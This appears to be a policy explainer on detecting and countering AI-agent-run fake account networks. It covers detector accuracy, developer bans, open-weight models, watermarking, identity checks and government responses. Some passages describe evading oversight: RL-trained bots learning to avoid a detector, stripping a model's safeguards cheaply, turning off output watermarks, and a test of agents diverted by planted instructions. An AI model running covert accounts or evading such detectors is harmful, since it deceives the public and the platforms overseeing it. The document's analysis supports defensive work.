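| Platform | Posts, logins, devices and links between accounts on its service | Single accounts or whole networks | The program behind an account, and activity elsewhere |
| Developer of a hosted model | Users' requests and the model's answers | A user's access to the model | What happens to the text afterwards |
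| Developer of a downloadable model | Almost nothing after the download | Future releases | Nearly all misuse |
| Government | Intelligence, court records and what companies pass on | Firms and people within its reach | Accounts that nobody has brought to its attention |

### How platforms find fake networks

Behavioural detection often starts with coincidences, such as the harbour town's forty fake accounts sharing a few internet addresses and liking one another's posts within minutes. Either could be innocent, since families share an internet connection and friends like each other's posts, but it is much harder to explain why forty supposed strangers do both. Meta's *Security* page describes removing such a network as a whole, which makes it harder for the operators to come back.

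Looking for AI-written text is less promising. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI text with 50% to 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and describes automated tools as unreliable on short posts. Many honest users also have AI polish what they write, so even a perfect text detector would not separate them from fake accounts.

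Meta trusts behavioural detection because operators struggle to fully hide how their accounts behave and connect, even with AI. But in August 2026, Meta expected defenders' advantage to be temporary.

Since Meta's evidence covers only the networks it caught, outsiders can't tell how many it missed. An older figure has the same problem. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Meta official told Canadian MPs that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year, over 99% of which it found before any user reported them. The 99% is a share of the disabled accounts, so it leaves out fake accounts that nobody noticed.

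The IntelEye case is a better test, because someone outside Meta knew roughly how many accounts there were, and Meta said it had removed most of them. This is good evidence that a platform can catch an agent-run network. But we don't know how long the accounts lasted or how they were detected, and IntelEye's co-founder admitted that the agents were not very good. The more than 30,000 accounts from which NATO StratCom COE bought fake engagement are contrary evidence, since they survived long enough to deliver it.

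Operators can also return after a takedown. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, went quiet in late January 2026 and reappeared in March with the same methods, this time targeting Hungary before its election. Meta concedes that disruption "rarely eliminates" a threat but says its systems typically block Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them. Repeated removal can therefore keep an operation's audience small even if the operation continues.

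### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers can measure a detector's errors if they plant the fake accounts themselves. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, added AI-written campaigns about invented organisations and rumours to a copy of real messages from 195 public Telegram channels. They posted nothing on Telegram. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns that showed the pattern it looked for. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, did much better. It found every campaign whose channels each pushed the message four times a day.

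Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel pushed a vague message only once a day, the detector's ten most suspicious channels included, on average, no more than one from the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to wrongly flag 16.6% of the genuine ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 wrong ones. The detector also wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to "alternative geopolitics", 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small. A platform that removed every flagged channel would therefore silence a much larger share of some political communities than of others.

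A newer detector, *TRACE-Bot* (2026), has much better figures. It combines an account's profile, behaviour and writing, and was 98.5% accurate on one English-language collection of human and AI-driven accounts and 97.5% accurate on another. Several older detectors did no better than guessing on the second collection. TRACE-Bot's accuracy there fell to 78% without profile information, so it might struggle with agents that take over old accounts with believable profiles.

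Even a detector this accurate would wrongly flag many real people on a large platform. Its published results imply that it caught 98.7% of the AI-driven accounts in the first collection and wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the human ones. If agents ran 1,000 of a platform's million accounts, the detector would catch 987 of them but also flag about 18,000 real people, so roughly 19 out of 20 flags would be wrong.

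Accounts that adapt are even harder to detect. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a test network with 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding a detector. Existing detectors were between 38.5% and 55.8% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. The participants' combined reports were 64.5% accurate, but nobody reported 38 of the bots. Combining people's reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone. The bots mainly learned when to post, like and follow, a narrower skill than a language-model agent has. Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part.

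A platform should be able to outperform these academic detectors because it also has login records and device data. Schroeder notes that outside researchers often see only fragments of a campaign, and that important signals may become clear only after it has unfolded. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, treats detectors' performance under real-world conditions, including deliberate evasion, as an open question.

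Real people also coordinate. Residents who oppose the pier might agree at a meeting to post their complaints on the same evening, which would make them look much like Carol's network. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that coordination does not always involve manipulation. Platforms therefore have good reason to treat a detector's flags as leads for human investigators, and to remove accounts only after finding evidence of false identities. This protects real users, but agents can open or take over new accounts while investigators work.

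### What AI developers can stop

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can ban an operator, but the operation may continue. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that one of the operations OpenAI shut down in October used ChatGPT to promote fake journalists. Only the platforms could remove the fake journalists' accounts. The operators could also switch to another model, much as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

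An AI company's ban does more damage to an operation that constantly needs the model. The automated commenters in the Israeli for-hire network got their text from one AI company's service. If that company had cut them off, the comments would have stopped on every platform at once, at least until the operators connected another model.

Open-weight models remove this point of control because their developers cannot interrupt an agent that runs on a private copy. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher the Times interviewed, said these models could create a new level of autonomy compared with closed systems from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts*. Open models are not necessarily more capable than closed ones.

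Removing a model's refusals can also be cheap. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two committee chairs write that someone could strip the safeguards from a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu with a few thousand dollars of computing. Using agents to run the 1,000 accounts in the earlier example would cost about the same for a week or two.

Developers can test a model before they release its weights, and withhold it if it seems too dangerous. But if they release a dangerous model by mistake, they can't recall the weights. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that a model that passes a badly designed test will spread around the world. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times by April 2026. The number of users is probably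 far smaller, because one person can download a model many times.

### The case for open models

Most people who download a model have no interest in fake accounts. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, accepts that people can use open weights for harm, but adds that open models are cheaper than closed ones and can run on users' own computers. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, which substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Researchers who study influence operations benefit too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used an open-weight model to simulate Telegram channels, and a company that screened requests for propaganda might have refused some of that work.

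Open models also add less to a covert campaign than their critics sometimes suggest. An operator without one could use a hosted model until the developer noticed, write simpler software or hire people. Chinese operators have done all three. An open model mainly adds privacy and continuity, which matter most in a long campaign.

Open-weight models probably matter less to China than to anyone else. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a Chinese state body could still ask one of them for private access to a model. An Iranian group or a small firm in Tel Aviv would have fewer alternatives. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes growing evidence that Iran and its proxies use open-weight models for propaganda because these models are easier to manipulate.

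Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese models for its own reasons. Government agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Such a restriction could eventually hinder foreign operators but would not hinder Chinese ones.

CNAS (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure matches a 2025 test by a US government centre, which measured how often outsiders could divert an agent from its user's task by planting instructions in what it read. The test did not measure how willingly the agents would run fake accounts. If anything, the result suggests that outsiders could disrupt a covert operator's DeepSeek agents more easily than American ones.

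### What governments are doing

**The United States** has cut back the offices that tracked foreign influence. Oxford Analytica, a consultancy, reports that funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapsed in December 2024 and that the department closed the center's successor in April 2025. It also reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered the Foreign Malign Influence Center scaled down. Other intelligence offices were to absorb its work.

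Officials defended the cuts mainly on grounds of free speech and efficiency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department office of helping to censor Americans, and Gabbard's office said the intelligence centre duplicated work done elsewhere. The free speech concern has some basis, since officials who track foreign accounts inevitably also read posts by Americans who agree with those accounts. But the government could have limited what the offices did with those posts without closing the offices.

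Oxford Analytica argues that the cuts weakened American defences and shifted the burden to companies and scattered government bodies. The Times reports that US intelligence agencies still helped trace the campaigns in 2026, so some capacity survived. The cuts may have done more harm to the government's efforts to inform the public. Intelligence officials regularly published updates on foreign interference before the 2024 election, but in 2026 the public learned about the Chinese campaign from unnamed officials in a newspaper.

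**Taiwan** combines criminal law with public fact-checking. Its Anti-Infiltration Act of 2020 forbids people to campaign or disrupt elections on the instructions of a hostile foreign power. Prosecutors can use the law against a local marketing firm that takes Beijing's money, but not against an operator in China. Volunteers also run Cofacts, a service that checks suspicious messages people forward to it. It works best against claims that many people see, and would help less against an agent that befriends one person in private.

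**The European Union** regulates both AI companies and platforms. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required AI companies to make their models' output identifiable as AI-generated. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), companies must also give the public tools to check whether their systems generated a piece of content, but only some have complied. Anthropic planned to mark Claude's text with patterns that can be detected with a secret key. The technology blogger John Gruber objected that this could make the writing worse and cause human text to be labelled as AI-generated.

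Such marks could help investigators recognise text from a hosted model, but they would do little against the campaigns in the Times report. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that picks its words and can turn the marking off. A short comment may also contain too few words for the mark to be detected reliably.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to fake accounts. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and lets approved researchers request internal data. In a filing under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, Meta reported that in late 2025 it disrupted a covert operation in Poland and Belarus before the operation built a real audience. Researchers with access to the underlying data could check such statements. X's screenshots, by contrast, gave Darren Linvill little more than a hashtag to search for.

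The United States and China could also cooperate. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, considers whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by private groups. In his essay, Chan stresses how cheaply anyone can now get a capable agentic model. An agreement might restrain commercial operators but would not restrain campaigns backed by either government.

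### Would limits on American companies help?

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs want the government to support American open-weight models, require companies to list the AI components in their products, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

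The chairs' main concerns are economic dependence and cyberattacks. They compare the models to the Chinese company Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to pay to replace. None of the five findings in the House Homeland Security Committee's report is about fake accounts, so it would be unfair to judge its proposals mainly by their effect on influence operations.

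That effect would probably be close to zero. A Chinese state operator could go on using Chinese models even if every company in the United States gave them up. A ban also wouldn't deprive the developers of much income, at least from the companies in the investigation. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

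A good American open-weight model could even help covert operators, who could download it too. This is a weak argument against building one, since they already have Chinese models to choose from. The chairs' proposals to share threat information are more relevant, because sharing could help companies recognise the same operator on different services.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

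Platforms could make fake accounts more expensive by requiring proof of identity. In the earlier example, the operator spent $250 a day replacing lost accounts at 50 cents each. If identity checks raised the price to $10, replacing them would cost $5,000 a day, ten times as much as running the agents. That might deter a small firm, but a government could afford it.

The main drawback of identity checks is the loss of anonymity. Chinese dissidents abroad, who are among the usual targets of these operations, would have to give platforms documents that a hacker or dishonest employee could pass to Beijing. In principle, cryptography can prove that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is. But someone must issue the proofs, and a government that issues its citizens' identity documents could give its own operators as many as they needed.

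Weak identity checks can be worse than none, because a "verified" tick would make Carol more believable. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue tick without X properly checking who they were.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) recommends better evidence of where accounts and content come from, and argues that this can make identity more reliable without restricting speech. It also suggests that platforms stop paying for engagement produced by fake accounts. That would hurt content farms, but a state that funds propaganda does not need the advertising revenue.

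### Labels and shared data

Labels for automated accounts would mostly identify honest ones, such as a weather service's bot, because covert campaigns would not label theirs. A labelling rule would still let platforms remove an undeclared agent without first proving that it belonged to a foreign campaign. However, readers might assume that any unlabelled account is human, and platforms might wrongly label people who use AI to translate or correct their posts.

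Sharing data about known networks costs less and does not require new rules for ordinary users. Meta already publishes technical details of the operations it removes so other companies can search for the same websites and patterns of behaviour. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* proposes going further with an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions. It could combine the partial evidence each organisation holds, but it would also give more people access to users' data.

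Sharing names between platforms would also spread errors. If one platform wrongly linked a real activist to a covert network and others copied the decision, the activist could lose every account at once. Platforms should check a shared name against their own records before removing anyone. Publishing details also helps operators learn what exposed them, so some evidence is more useful if companies exchange it privately. US officials could privately give platforms the names of the Chinese accounts without revealing their sources to the public.
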